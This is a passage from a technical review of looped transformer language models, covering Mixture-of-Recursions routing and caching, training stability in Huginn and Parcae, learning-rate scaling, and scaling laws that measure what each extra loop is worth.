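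In the example, "old" misses the second loop because "without" and "warning", which come later in the sentence, scored higher. This ranking works during training because the whole sentence is available, but it makes the number of loops a token gets depend on words the model is supposed to be predicting. During generation, those words do not exist yet, so the model cannot rank "old" against them.

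Bae and colleagues tried two fixes. One is a second router that learns to predict the main router's selections, without affecting the rest of the model during training, and replaces the main router during generation. The other is an auxiliary loss on the main router that pushes the scores of selected tokens towards 1 and the rest towards 0. A token's score depends only on its own hidden state, which contains no information from later tokens. Once the two groups of scores are far apart, a fixed cut-off can therefore replace the ranking.

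The auxiliary loss worked better. With a single linear layer as the router, the decisions it could make at generation time matched the training-time selections 99.2% of the time. But almost no scores fall between those of the accepted and rejected tokens, so it is hard to change how many tokens each loop accepts after training.

### Token-choice routing and the balancing problem

In token-choice routing, the router assigns each token a probability for every possible depth once, before the first loop. If "bridge" gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for one, two and three loops, it goes through two, the most probable depth. Tokens don't compete for places in a loop, so the choice of depth doesn't leak information about later tokens.

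But nothing limits how many tokens choose the same depth, either. A router that sends nearly all of them to one depth wastes the flexibility it was meant to provide, and the cost of a batch becomes hard to predict. One remedy is a balancing loss,

balancing loss = α × Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the average probability of depth i, fᵢ is the share of tokens that choose it multiplied by the number of depths, and α sets the strength. With three depths and an even split, every fᵢ is 1 and every Pᵢ is 1/3, so the sum is 1. If every token chooses the same depth with certainty, the sum is 3. The alternative is to add a bias to each depth's score when the router chooses, and to raise the bias of underused depths and lower that of overused ones after each batch.

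Strict balancing made the router barely better than random assignment. With α = 0.1 and a small two-layer network as the router, the busiest depth got only 20% more than an equal share of tokens, but the loss was 3.024, compared with 3.027 for random assignment. With α = 0.01, the excess rose to 68% and the loss fell to 2.912. The lowest loss in these tests, 2.908, came from a bias-adjusted run that sent about 93% of the tokens to one depth, which is close to having no routing at all.

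Token-choice also did worse in the main comparison. At equal estimated FLOPs and three loops, its loss was 2.916, compared with 2.793 for expert-choice and 2.847 for a plain looped model that sent every token through all three loops. This is likely because the token-choice router fixes each token's depth before the shared block has run, while the expert-choice router uses an updated hidden state before each loop.

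### Keys and values for tokens that stopped

As a model generates text, it stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. A token that stops after one loop produces no keys and values for the second and third, so these are missing when a later token goes deeper. Bae and colleagues tested two ways to handle the missing entries.

Recursion-wise caching gives each loop its own cache, which holds entries only for the tokens that went through that loop. In the example, "without" can attend to only "collapsed" and itself in the third loop. The three caches hold 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 sets of entries, a third fewer than the 18 needed if every token went through all three loops, so the cache takes a third less memory. Attention also takes less compute. Only a third of the tokens reach the third loop, and they attend only to each other, so attention there takes one-ninth of the usual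 work. The drawback is that tokens in deeper loops can't attend to those that stopped earlier.

Recursive sharing stores only the first loop's key and value entries and uses them in every loop. This takes six sets of entries, a third of the full number, and every loop can still attend to all earlier tokens. The model also needs to run only the first loop over a prompt before it starts to generate. However, the later loops work with keys and values from an earlier stage of the computation. Each loop must also read the whole cache again, so memory traffic does not fall.

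With expert-choice routing, sharing raised the loss from 2.793 to 2.798 at equal FLOPs and lowered average accuracy from 42.6% to 41.9%. With token-choice routing, it lowered the loss from 2.936 to 2.916 in a shorter test, perhaps because full access to the context makes up for poor routing.

### Results at equal FLOPs and equal tokens

The main experiments use the 360M design, expert-choice routing and separate caches. Bae and colleagues count only the forward pass in their FLOPs, so the full training run takes about three times the FLOPs listed in the table. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks.

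| Model | Stored parameters | Training tokens | Forward FLOPs | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 315 million | 20 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Plain looped, 2 loops | 167 million | 20 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| MoR, 2 loops, equal tokens | 167 million | 20 billion | 12.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.775 | 42.9% |
| MoR, 2 loops, equal FLOPs | 167 million | 27 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.751 | 43.1% |
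| Plain looped, 3 loops | 118 million | 20 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.847 | 41.5% |
| MoR, 3 loops, equal tokens | 118 million | 20 billion | 11.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.825 | 41.8% |
| MoR, 3 loops, equal FLOPs | 118 million | 30 billion | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.793 | 42.6% |

The two-loop MoR beats the standard model on both measures with about half the parameters. When trained on the same number of tokens, it also took 19% less time to train and used 25% less peak memory. The three-loop MoR has a slightly higher loss than the standard model at equal FLOPs.

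These runs let us separate the effect of sharing layers from that of routing. The next table breaks down the change in loss from the standard model to MoR at equal FLOPs. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Step | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the layers, all tokens at full depth | +0.026 | +0.064 | +0.096 |
| Add routing, same number of tokens | −0.033 | −0.022 | −0.026 |
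| Spend the saved FLOPs on more text | −0.024 | −0.032 | −0.032 |
| Total | −0.031 | +0.010 | +0.038 |

Sharing layers saves memory but makes predictions worse, and each added loop makes them worse still. All of the improvement comes from routing and the additional training text it makes possible. That text has to be available, which was no problem here because the dataset had 220 billion tokens.

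Surprisingly, routing improves the loss at equal tokens even though it removes computation. The update rule may partly explain this, because MoR adds each loop's scaled output to the state that entered the loop, and the formula for the plain looped model has no such addition.

### Longer training narrows the lead

Bae and colleagues also trained three-loop models at four sizes, each with three compute budgets. The table gives MoR's loss minus the standard model's at equal FLOPs, so a negative number means MoR had the lower loss.

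| Standard model | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 16.5 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | +0.016 | +0.073 | +0.106 |
| 360M | −0.276 | −0.094 | +0.010 |
| 730M | −0.386 | −0.075 | +0.039 |
| 1.7B | −1.017 | −0.402 | −0.034 |

At the smallest model size, MoR does worse than the standard model at every budget. At the largest budget, its average accuracy is 38.1%, four points below the standard model and also below the plain looped model. Bae and colleagues suggest that a shared block this small has too little capacity.

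At every model size, MoR does worse relative to the standard model as the compute budget grows. Its largest wins come from models that had barely been trained. The 1.7B standard model was trained on only 0.6 billion tokens at the smallest budget and 4.8 billion at the largest, or about three per parameter. A model trained on so little text gains a lot from the extra tokens that routing lets it process within the same budget. With longer training, the extra text helps less and MoR's smaller parameter count matters more.

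A laboratory with a fixed budget would also choose the best model size for it. At the largest budget, 730M is the best of the four sizes for both designs, and the standard model has the lower loss (2.705 nats versus 2.744). The best MoR model beats the best standard model by 0.030 nats at the middle budget and loses to it by 0.010 nats at the smallest.

MoR looks better when memory is also limited. The 730M MoR model stores 252 million non-embedding parameters, fewer than the 315 million in the 360M standard model. With the same training FLOPs, it reaches a loss of 2.744, compared with 2.782 for the standard model. A plain looped model of the same size as the MoR model reaches 2.789, so MoR's advantage comes from routing.

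### Does the router find the hard tokens?

Bae and colleagues illustrate the router's choices with a few coloured passages, and conclude that tokens with more important meanings get more loops. In their main example, content-rich tokens such as "Drugs" take three loops, as this explanation predicts. But function words such as "and" take two, while words of moderate importance usually take one, and the explanation predicts the opposite order for these two groups.

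Learned selection outperformed random selection when both kept the same number of tokens in each loop. With three loops and 10 billion training tokens, the best learned router gave a loss of 2.867, compared with 2.934 for random selection.

Whether the selection has to depend on what the tokens are is less clear. Two router designs that Bae and colleagues rejected always sent the same positions to the last loop, regardless of the words there. Their losses were 2.872 and 2.887, much closer to the best router than to random selection, although the first had an average accuracy of only 36.2%, compared with 40.1% for the best router. Differences between single runs are also noisy. In the same series of experiments, a standard model with 30 layers had a loss 0.04 nats lower than one with 32. The routing gain at equal tokens is more believable than any one of these figures because it appears at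 all three loop counts.

### Throughput

All loops use the same weights, so a server can process tokens at different loops in one batch. When a token exits early, another request takes its place and the processor stays busy. Bae and colleagues found that, with this method, the four-loop model generated up to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as the standard model when using the largest batch that fits in memory.

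That is probably more than a user would get. The timing leaves out the work of storing and updating keys and values, which better engineering should reduce, according to the paper. The tests also started without a prompt and generated about 256 tokens per request. The four-loop model is the weakest of the three, with a loss 0.038 nats above the standard model's.

### Later work on token-level depth

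Later studies have revisited both the choice of depth and the gaps in the cache. *T-LoopFormer* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returned to token-choice routing and got much better results with it than MoR had. The model stores three layers and runs them up to eight times. The router reads each token's embedding, and the token continues while its probability of needing at least one more loop is above one half. After 25 billion training tokens, the model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 20.13, compared with 20.17 for a 24-layer standard model with about 1 billion parameters.

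Tokens took 3.69 loops on average, so T-LoopFormer matched 24 distinct layers with about 11 layer executions. This result is far better than any in the MoR experiments and needs independent confirmation. T-LoopFormer was only slightly faster, at 0.197 milliseconds per token compared with 0.202. With a limit of four loops, it did clearly worse than a 12-layer standard model (23.6 compared with 21.69). Yu and colleagues did not include MoR as a baseline.

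*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) offers a third way to fill the gaps in the cache. When a token stops, the model reuses that token's last available keys and values in place of the missing deeper ones. This worked on the released Ouro models without retraining. Averaged over six benchmarks, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 58.5% at 2.30 loops per token, compared with 48.9% at a fixed two loops and 61.8% at three. A random mixture of two-loop and three-loop answers with the same average depth would score about 53%, so Ouro's gate helps here.

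However, Mishra and colleagues found that most tokens stopped at the same loop as the token before them. They attribute this to Ouro's entropy term, which applies to each token separately. They propose applying it to the average over a batch instead, so that individual tokens can commit to different loops. MoR's balancing loss already uses averages in this way.

Cache gaps also cause problems in looped models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. According to *CHASE* (2026), skipping loops makes perplexity diverge unless the model is adapted to the gaps. An adapted model matches or beats full computation while running about half the loops, but deeper models without loops are still better at equal FLOPs.

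Other groups have applied the idea beyond language-model pretraining. *MoR4Rec* (2026) uses token-choice routing to recommend items from a user's history, and *MoR-MLLM* (2026) applies MoR to multimodal models. In *Mixture of Latent Recursions for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the loops run inside small modules that adapt an existing model, and a fixed target distribution keeps the depths balanced. *Soft Mixture-of-Recursions* (2026) combines the outputs of all loops in an image model with learned weights. This avoids choosing a single depth for each token, but every token has to run every loop.

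None of this tests MoR as a way to pretrain large language models. The largest design in the original paper has 0.67 billion stored parameters outside the embedding table and was trained on 6.5 billion tokens. The largest training run used about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, counting the backward pass, which is roughly one ten-thousandth of what Ouro-2.6B used. Bae and colleagues say the next step is to train models above 3 billion parameters on much more text. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an MoR pretraining run at that scale or independently replicated the original results.

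## How is repeated use of the same layers kept stable in training?

Zhu and colleagues cut the number of loops in Ouro from eight to four after its loss spiked during training. Looped models are prone to this instability because they apply the same transformation repeatedly to its own output, so a slight tendency to enlarge or shrink the hidden state compounds with every loop. Since 2025, researchers have identified several causes of the instability and proposed fixes for each.

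### Growth, decay and gradients

The simplest picture replaces the hidden state with a single number h, which each loop multiplies by a fixed factor a:

hₜ₊₁ = a × hₜ.

If each loop multiplies the hidden state h by 1.1, h is 21 times as large after 32 loops, and its values soon become too large for training to handle. With a factor of 0.9, only 3% of the starting value remains, and further loops change almost nothing. The hidden state can also grow in a deep standard transformer, but the layers have different weights, so if one layer stretches it in some direction, the next won't necessarily do the same.

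The backward pass multiplies the gradients in the same way. With a factor of 1.1 per loop, the gradient from the last of 32 loops is 21 times as large by the time it reaches the first. The shared weights also accumulate a gradient from every loop, and each update to them changes all the loops at once. An update that would be safe for a layer that runs once can therefore be too large for one that runs 32 times.

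Many looped models add the input back in at every loop. In the simple picture, with e as the input,

hₜ₊₁ = a × hₜ + e.

Starting from zero with a = 0.9, h reaches 9.7e after 32 loops and levels off near 10e. With a = 1, it reaches 32e after 32 loops and keeps climbing, and with a = 1.1 it reaches 201e. A factor below 1 therefore no longer erases the input, because the state settles at a value that depends on the input.

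### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) used this kind of re-injection in Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters described in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Huginn has two entry layers, a looped block of four layers and two exit layers, all of width 5,280. The looped block holds about 1.5 billion parameters, the entry and exit layers together another 1.5 billion, and the embedding table 0.5 billion. At 32 loops, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

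The loop starts from a random state. Before each pass, a learned matrix merges the current state with the output of the entry layers. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, where every step needs the data as well as the current estimate. If the input were supplied only at the start, the result of a long loop would depend entirely on its starting point. When the input was merged in before every pass, the hidden states followed similar paths from different random starts.

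Huginn's loop count varies at random during training, with an average of about 32. Most draws fall below the average, but a few are much higher. The model therefore has to make usable predictions at many depths, and a user can later choose how many loops to run.

Huginn uses truncated backpropagation to limit compute and memory when the sampled number of loops is large. The model runs every loop forward, but the backward pass goes through only the last eight. In a 32-loop pass, the first 24 loops need no backward computation, and their intermediate results need not stay in memory. The entry layers still learn because their output goes into each of the last eight loops. However, the gradient omits the effect of the shared weights in the earlier loops.

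Truncation also affects estimates of how much compute Huginn used. Gao and colleagues multiply its 3.5 billion parameters by 32 and conclude that it should be compared with a standard model of 112 billion parameters. That is too high, because only 1.5 billion of the parameters repeat. Geiping and colleagues estimate that a 32-loop forward pass uses about as much compute as a forward pass of a standard model with 50 billion parameters, and that training uses close to as much as training one with 32 billion.

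Huginn was trained on 795 billion tokens from public sources, using up to 4,096 AMD processors on the Frontier supercomputer. Most of the data is web text, scientific writing and code, with far more code and mathematics than usual and some instruction data included from the start. There was enough compute for only one full run, so other mixtures could not be tested. The learning rate was never lowered from its peak, although lowering it towards the end of training usually improves a model.

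### Two runs that failed

Every form of normalisation that Geiping and colleagues tried worked about equally well in small models, but their first two full-size runs failed in different ways.

The first run added the input to the state, and its loss soon stopped falling. Each loop had made the hidden states of different tokens more alike, until they were all the same. For the second run, Geiping and colleagues merged the input and state through a learned matrix, rescaled the embeddings and switched to a common layout that normalises only the input of each stage. The tokens' hidden states stayed distinct after an unstable start, but the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted equally well with one loop and with 32.

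The third run succeeded. It normalised the hidden state before and after each stage, and its peak learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁵ (though the paper's list of optimiser settings gives 5 × 10⁻⁴), a tenth of the first run's. Because both changes came at once, it is impossible to tell from these runs how much each contributed.

The second failure is more troubling for anyone reading older results, because its loss curve looked like a mediocre model's. Only a test at several loop counts showed that the model had never learned to use looping.

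### Where Huginn's gains stop

The table shows the finished model's percent accuracy at different loop counts. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. In WinoGrande, the model identifies what a pronoun refers to, and in HellaSwag, it chooses how a passage continues. Guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the others.

| Loops | ARC-Easy | MMLU | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
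| 1 | 34.9 | 23.6 | 49.4 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.3 | 55.2 | 36.1 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 55.6 | 45.1 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 29.2 | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 65.2 |

ARC-Easy scores improve little after eight loops, while MMLU scores rise above chance only after that. The jump in the HellaSwag score at 32 loops is doubtful, because Geiping and colleagues report that the model gets close to its best HellaSwag score with eight. HellaSwag has two common scoring rules, and the rows may mix scores from both.

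On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Huginn solves none of the problems with one loop and 35% to 42% of them with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the scoring treats the answer's format. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levels off later when the prompt contains more worked examples. It levels off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one, and about 32 with 25 to 50.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that runs the block once. After 180 billion tokens, it scored about 2% on GSM8K and 73% on SciQ, a set of science questions, while the looped model scored 9% to 10% and 81% at the same stage. The two models have the same number of parameters, but the single-pass model executes eight layers and the looped one 132. Because this gap in computation is unusually large, the comparison shows only that the extra loops improve performance.

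### Parcae limits what carries over

Huginn's extra normalisation treats the symptom, by rescaling the state after it has grown. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, look for the cause in the step that carries the state from one loop to the next. They write a loop as

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e),

where h and e are now vectors, A and B are matrices, and R stands for everything the transformer layers add. Without R, this is the simple recurrence from above with a matrix in place of the factor a. Standard control theory then applies: the state stays bounded if every eigenvalue of A, which is the factor by which A stretches a particular direction, has a size below 1.

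Earlier designs don't guarantee that the eigenvalues of A stay below 1. In models that add the input to the state, A is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1. In Huginn, A is part of the learned merging matrix, and nothing constrains its values during training. Prairie and colleagues found that runs that diverged had learned an A with at least one eigenvalue of 1 or more, while in successful runs every eigenvalue stayed below 1.

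Parcae, their own design, makes A diagonal, so that each coordinate of the hidden state has its own factor

aᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ × exp(αᵢ)).

Training adjusts α and the positive step size Δ, but the exponent is always negative, so the factor aᵢ stays between 0 and 1. For example, if Δᵢ = 1 and exp(αᵢ) = 0.1, aᵢ is about 0.90. The model can therefore learn how quickly each coordinate decays, but it cannot learn a factor that amplifies it.

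In a test at five learning rates, a model of Huginn's type without the extra normalisation trained successfully only at the lowest, 2 × 10⁻⁴. With the normalisation, it trained at rates up to 4 × 10⁻⁴, and Parcae trained at all five, up to 10⁻³. Prairie and colleagues also tested a looped version of a 140-million-parameter transformer, which diverged at first but trained normally once they constrained A. This result supports their explanation better than the eigenvalues of failed runs do, because those might have grown as a result of the divergence.

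However, the guarantee covers only the linear part of the loop. At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae trained smoothly for about 150,000 steps and then became unstable, although the eigenvalues of A were still within bounds. Prairie and colleagues traced the instability to a layer in the entry block, whose output had become very large before it reached the loop. They fixed the problem by normalising that output.

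A third fix changes how the random loop count is drawn. Huginn draws one count for the whole batch on each processor, which makes successive training steps very uneven. Parcae draws a separate count for each text in the batch. This removed loss spikes and greatly improved predictions at low loop counts, but added 1.8% to training time. A 100-million-parameter model's perplexity fell from 36.8 to 17.2 at four loops, but only from 13.8 to 13.6 at 16 loops.

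Prairie and colleagues also tested how many loops the backward pass should cover. When it covered only four, models trained with an average of 14 to 32 loops did slightly worse than one trained with an average of eight, despite the extra computation. When they held the average at 20 and extended the backward pass from 4 loops to 12, the loss fell from 2.500 to 2.474. Training with many loops is apparently hard when the gradient covers only the last few. Parcae therefore backpropagates through half the average number of loops.

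### Parcae against earlier models

At 100 million parameters, Parcae reached a perplexity of 13.59, compared with 14.23 for a Huginn-type model with the same parameters and data. At 350 million, the figures were 10.09 and 10.76, according to Together AI's *Parcae* (2026), a summary by the company that supplied the compute. The second difference is 0.064 nats. Prairie and colleagues tuned the settings for the older design and reused them for Parcae, so the comparison should, if anything, favour the older design.

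The next table compares Parcae with standard transformers that store about as many parameters and were trained on the same data. Parcae loops the middle third of its layers eight times. Core is the average score on a set of standard language-model tests.

| Size | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, Parcae | Core, standard | Core, Parcae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 21.48 | 19.06 | 13.00 | 14.04 |
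| 370M | 15.79 | 14.49 | 17.46 | 20.00 |
| 770M | 13.08 | 12.49 | 22.42 | 25.07 |
| 1.3B | 11.95 | 11.42 | 25.45 | 28.44 |

Parcae has lower loss at every size tested, but its advantage shrinks from 0.12 nats at the smallest size to about 0.045 at the two largest. It also runs a third of the layers eight times, with gradients through four of the loops, which takes about 2.4 times as many training FLOPs per token as running every layer once.

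Together AI advertises Parcae as having the quality of a transformer twice its size. This claim rests on the Core scores, where the 770M Parcae comes within 0.4 points of the 1.3B standard model. In loss, it closes only about half of the gap between the smaller and larger standard models. By the same FLOP count, it also needs more training compute per token than the 1.3B model.

### More loops or more text?

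Prairie and colleagues then studied how to divide a fixed budget of training FLOPs between loops and tokens, keeping the number of parameters constant. For each budget, they trained models with different average loop counts, giving fewer tokens to those with more loops, and found the combination with the lowest loss. The best loop count grew roughly as the 0.40 power of the budget and the best number of tokens as the 0.78 power. With ten times the compute, the best combination therefore has about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens.

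The table compares Core scores for the best loop count with those of a Parcae model that runs its layers once and uses the whole budget for text.

| Size | Training FLOPs | Best loop count | Core, looped | Core, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140M | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140M | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140M | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140M | 16 × 10¹⁸ | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
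| 140M | 64 × 10¹⁸ | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370M | 32 × 10¹⁸ | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370M | 64 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370M | 128 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

The looped models always had lower loss, but on Core they pulled ahead reliably only at the largest budgets. By then the one-pass models had seen a lot of text for their size. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, the 140M model saw about 76 billion tokens at the top budget, or more than 500 per parameter, and more text helps such a small model very little. So once a small model has trained on plenty of text, loops are a better use of compute than more text. The experiment did not test using the compute to train a larger standard model, which most laboratories would consider first.

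### Running more loops than in training

Geiping and colleagues hoped that a recurrent block would let a model go on computing indefinitely. Parcae's results are less generous. Prairie and colleagues ran their models for up to twice the average number of training loops, and at all four sizes the gains levelled off close to that average. The loss follows

loss after T loops = floor + Z × exp(−z × T/μ),

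where μ is the average number of loops in training, Z and z are fitted constants, and the floor depends on μ and the amount of training text. Since T appears only as a fraction of μ, a model trained with twelve loops needs three times as many as one trained with four to get equally close to its floor. Training with more loops can lower the floor, but it also makes the model slower to reach it.

Extra loops did no lasting damage in these models, whereas Ouro lost accuracy after the fourth loop. A likely reason is that these models trained with random loop counts and re-inject the input, while Ouro trained at fixed counts and passes only the hidden state back to its first layer. Even so, a looped model's useful depth at test time seems to be roughly the depth it was trained at.

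### A learning rate that survives a change of loop count

Parcae widens the range of learning rates at which a looped model can train. In *Loop-μP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to keep the best learning rate the same when the number of loops changes. They start from how the layers' contributions add up in the hidden state.

In an untrained standard transformer, different layers contribute vectors that point in nearly unrelated directions. Sixteen such vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 4, the square root of 16. A looped layer contributes similar vectors each time, and if they all pointed the same way, sixteen would add up to length 16. Even if the contributions are only partly aligned, their sum grows in proportion to the number of loops N. The growth is linear here, not exponential as with the factor of 1.1, because these models normalise the input to every stage,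 which limits the size of each contribution.

Loop-μP multiplies every contribution to the hidden state by 1/N, where N is the number of loops, which cancels the growth. The same factor offsets the build-up of weight-update effects over the loops, so the learning rate needs no correction for the loop count. A stack of L distinct layers gets a further factor of 1/√L, as in earlier work on deep standard models. Treating loops as ordinary extra depth would give a factor of 1/√N, and the hidden state would still grow. Wang and colleagues prove that 1/N is right for very wide linear networks under plain gradient descent. For real transformers with the usual optimiser, the argument needs extra assumptions, so the case for 1/N relies more on experiments.

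The experiments covered models with 12, 24 and 48 distinct layers and one to eight loops, each trained on 10 billion tokens. With the 1/N factor, the best base learning rate was 1.25 × 10⁻³ in every case, up to an executed depth of 384 layers. Without it, the best rate for the 12-layer model fell to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ at eight loops, and rates of 3 × 10⁻³ or more made training diverge at four or more loops. A stronger factor, N to the power −3/2, shrank the contributions too much, and the best rate rose to 3 × 10⁻³. The 1/N models also reached the lowest loss at every loop count above one, even when each alternative used its own best learning rate.

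### What each loop adds to the sum

A single factor of 1/N treats all loops alike. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) examines more generally how much weight each block's update should have in the next block's input. Ordinary addition gives every update a weight of 1, so the total weight grows with each loop. Another design, Attention Residuals, learns the weights but makes the original input and the updates share a fixed total, so strengthening the updates weakens the original input.

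Loopback keeps the input at a weight of 1 and shrinks the weights of older updates geometrically. If they halved at every step back, for example, the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … would never exceed 2, however long the loop ran. A small attention step then redistributes this total according to what the updates contain. The model stores the updates rather than each block's full output, because that output already includes everything before it, and weighting it would count the earlier updates again.

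Among nine designs with the same executed depth and training text, Loopback had the lowest validation loss and the highest average over thirteen tasks at the three smallest of its five sizes, from 191 to 778 million parameters. The other eight were a standard transformer and seven looped models with different residual rules. At all five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, Loopback had slightly lower loss than a standard transformer of equal depth. How a looped model compares with a standard one can therefore depend on its residual rule, which many earlier comparisons copied unchanged from standard transformers.

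### Could poor tuning explain older negative results?

Some of the reported instability probably comes from the training recipe rather than from looping. In Wang and colleagues' setting, a researcher who tuned the learning rate on a standard model and then looped the model eight times without rescaling the rate would be using one that is two-thirds too high. A researcher who tried Huginn's design only at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ in Prairie and colleagues' setting would have concluded that it doesn't train at all. Wang and colleagues note that Ouro's developers chose a cautious learning rate because they lacked the resources to search for the best one, so Ouro's move from eight loops to four may also reflect the recipe more than any limit of looping.

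Wang and colleagues' learning-rate sweeps come closest to testing this idea, because they show that the best learning rate shifts and that a better residual factor lowers the loss. But the sweeps only compare looped models with one another. They do not repeat, with corrected scaling, an earlier comparison in which a standard model did better, such as the iso-depth runs in the Ouro paper.

Short training runs can also be misleading. Bae and colleagues found that layer-loops performed clearly worse than model-loops after 10 billion tokens, but in Gao and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, the layer-loop moved ahead after about 1.2 trillion tokens.

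## How much is one more loop worth?

Running a block of layers a second time takes as much computation as running a new block of the same size. If the repeat improved the model as much as the new block would, looping would save memory without requiring extra training compute. Schwethelm and colleagues used a scaling law to measure how far a loop falls short of that. A scaling law is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from model size, the amount of training text and, in this case, the loop count.

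### 116 runs at equal depth

The main experiment uses the iso-depth family described earlier, in which every model executes 20 layers, so models with more loops have fewer distinct layers. Schwethelm and colleagues trained 29 models at each loop count (one, two, four and eight) on educational web text. They used six compute budgets from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a 50-fold range, and tried several model widths at each budget. A wider model uses more compute per token, so it trains on less text within the same budget.

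The learning rate can distort such comparisons, but the rate the study used throughout suited both kinds of model. In tests on the standard and four-loop models, it gave a loss within 0.005 nats of the lowest.

At every budget, the best standard model beat the best two-loop model by 0.03 to 0.06 nats, the best four-loop model by 0.05 to 0.08 and the best eight-loop model by 0.09 to 0.12. The best looped models were mostly wider than the best standard model, though they stored fewer parameters.

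### The exponent φ

The usual scaling law for standard models, known as the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

L is the loss on held-out text, N is the number of parameters outside the embedding, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little training text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

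Schwethelm and colleagues split N into the parameters that run once, N_once, and those inside the loop, N_rec, and gave the second group a weight that depends on the loop count r:

L = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β).

The exponent φ (phi) measures how much extra loops improve the model. A block that runs r times counts as r^φ distinct blocks. If φ = 1, a block that runs four times counts as four distinct blocks. If φ = 0, it counts as only one, and the extra passes use compute without improving the model.

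The best fit to all 116 runs has φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block are therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 distinct blocks, and eight passes are worth about 2.6.

### What the exponent means for one model

A model with 100 million unshared parameters and 100 million in the loop stores 200 million parameters however many times the loop runs. With four loops, its effective size is 100 + 1.89 × 100 = 289 million parameters, and it uses as much compute per token as a standard model with 100 + 4 × 100 = 500 million. The table gives the same calculation for other loop counts, in millions of parameters.

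| Loops | Stored | Effective size | Standard model with the same compute per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 238 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 | 289 | 500 |
| 8 | 200 | 360 | 900 |

The second loop adds 38 million effective parameters, the third 28 million and the fourth 23 million. Each loop uses as much compute per token as 100 million new parameters would.

Effective size is the size of the standard model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text, though not necessarily with the same compute. A 289-million-parameter standard model would match the four-loop model here with 42% less training compute, but it would take up 45% more memory.

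Schwethelm and colleagues give the example of a standard model with 20 layers and 1 billion parameters. The four-loop version of the same width stores 8 layers, plus a small layer that feeds the input back into each loop, for about 410 million parameters in total. It performs like a standard model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as the 1-billion-parameter model.

The estimate holds up reasonably well within the study. The three smallest budgets give φ = 0.44, and the three largest give 0.49. Adding models with executed depths of 18 and 24 layers gives 0.47. Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one standard and one four-loop model at about 20 times the grid's largest budget. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, a gap within the range for four loops at the smaller budgets.

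### Changes in training and architecture move φ

φ depends on how the model is built and trained, so 0.46 is the value for one recipe. Schwethelm and colleagues measured it again after two changes, using the four smaller budgets, where the original recipe gives 0.45.

The first change was truncated backpropagation, which Huginn and Parcae also use. The backward pass covered only the last half of the loops. This saved about 30% of the training FLOPs per token, which were used to train on more text. The loss fell because of the extra text and a shift towards wider models, which need more compute to run after training. But φ also fell, to 0.38, so four passes were worth 1.7 distinct blocks instead of 1.9. This is probably because the early loops no longer get an accurate training signal.

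The second change added hyperconnections, which carry two parallel copies of the hidden state from loop to loop and mix them with learned weights. This raised φ to 0.65, making four passes worth about 2.4 distinct blocks. At some budgets, the two-loop model matched or beat the standard one. But the standard model did not have hyperconnections, so part of this gain might disappear if both models had them.

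Loss alone would have made both changes look like improvements to looping. φ shows that only hyperconnections made each loop more useful.

### Counting forward and backward loops separately

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied truncation more closely in *Truncate or Not?*, with 592 training runs. They used the architecture and most of the training recipe from Schwethelm and colleagues, but kept the number of stored parameters fixed instead of the depth, so more loops mean more computation. The main models have 58 million to 919 million parameters outside the embedding and run up to 16 loops. For each loop count, they varied how many loops the backward pass covered, giving fifteen combinations.

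Their law also gives the looped parameters a weight, but the weight depends on two numbers: r, the loops the model runs forward, and b, the final loops that the backward pass covers. In place of r^φ, it uses

g(r, b) = exp[c × (1 − r^(−p) × b^(−q))],

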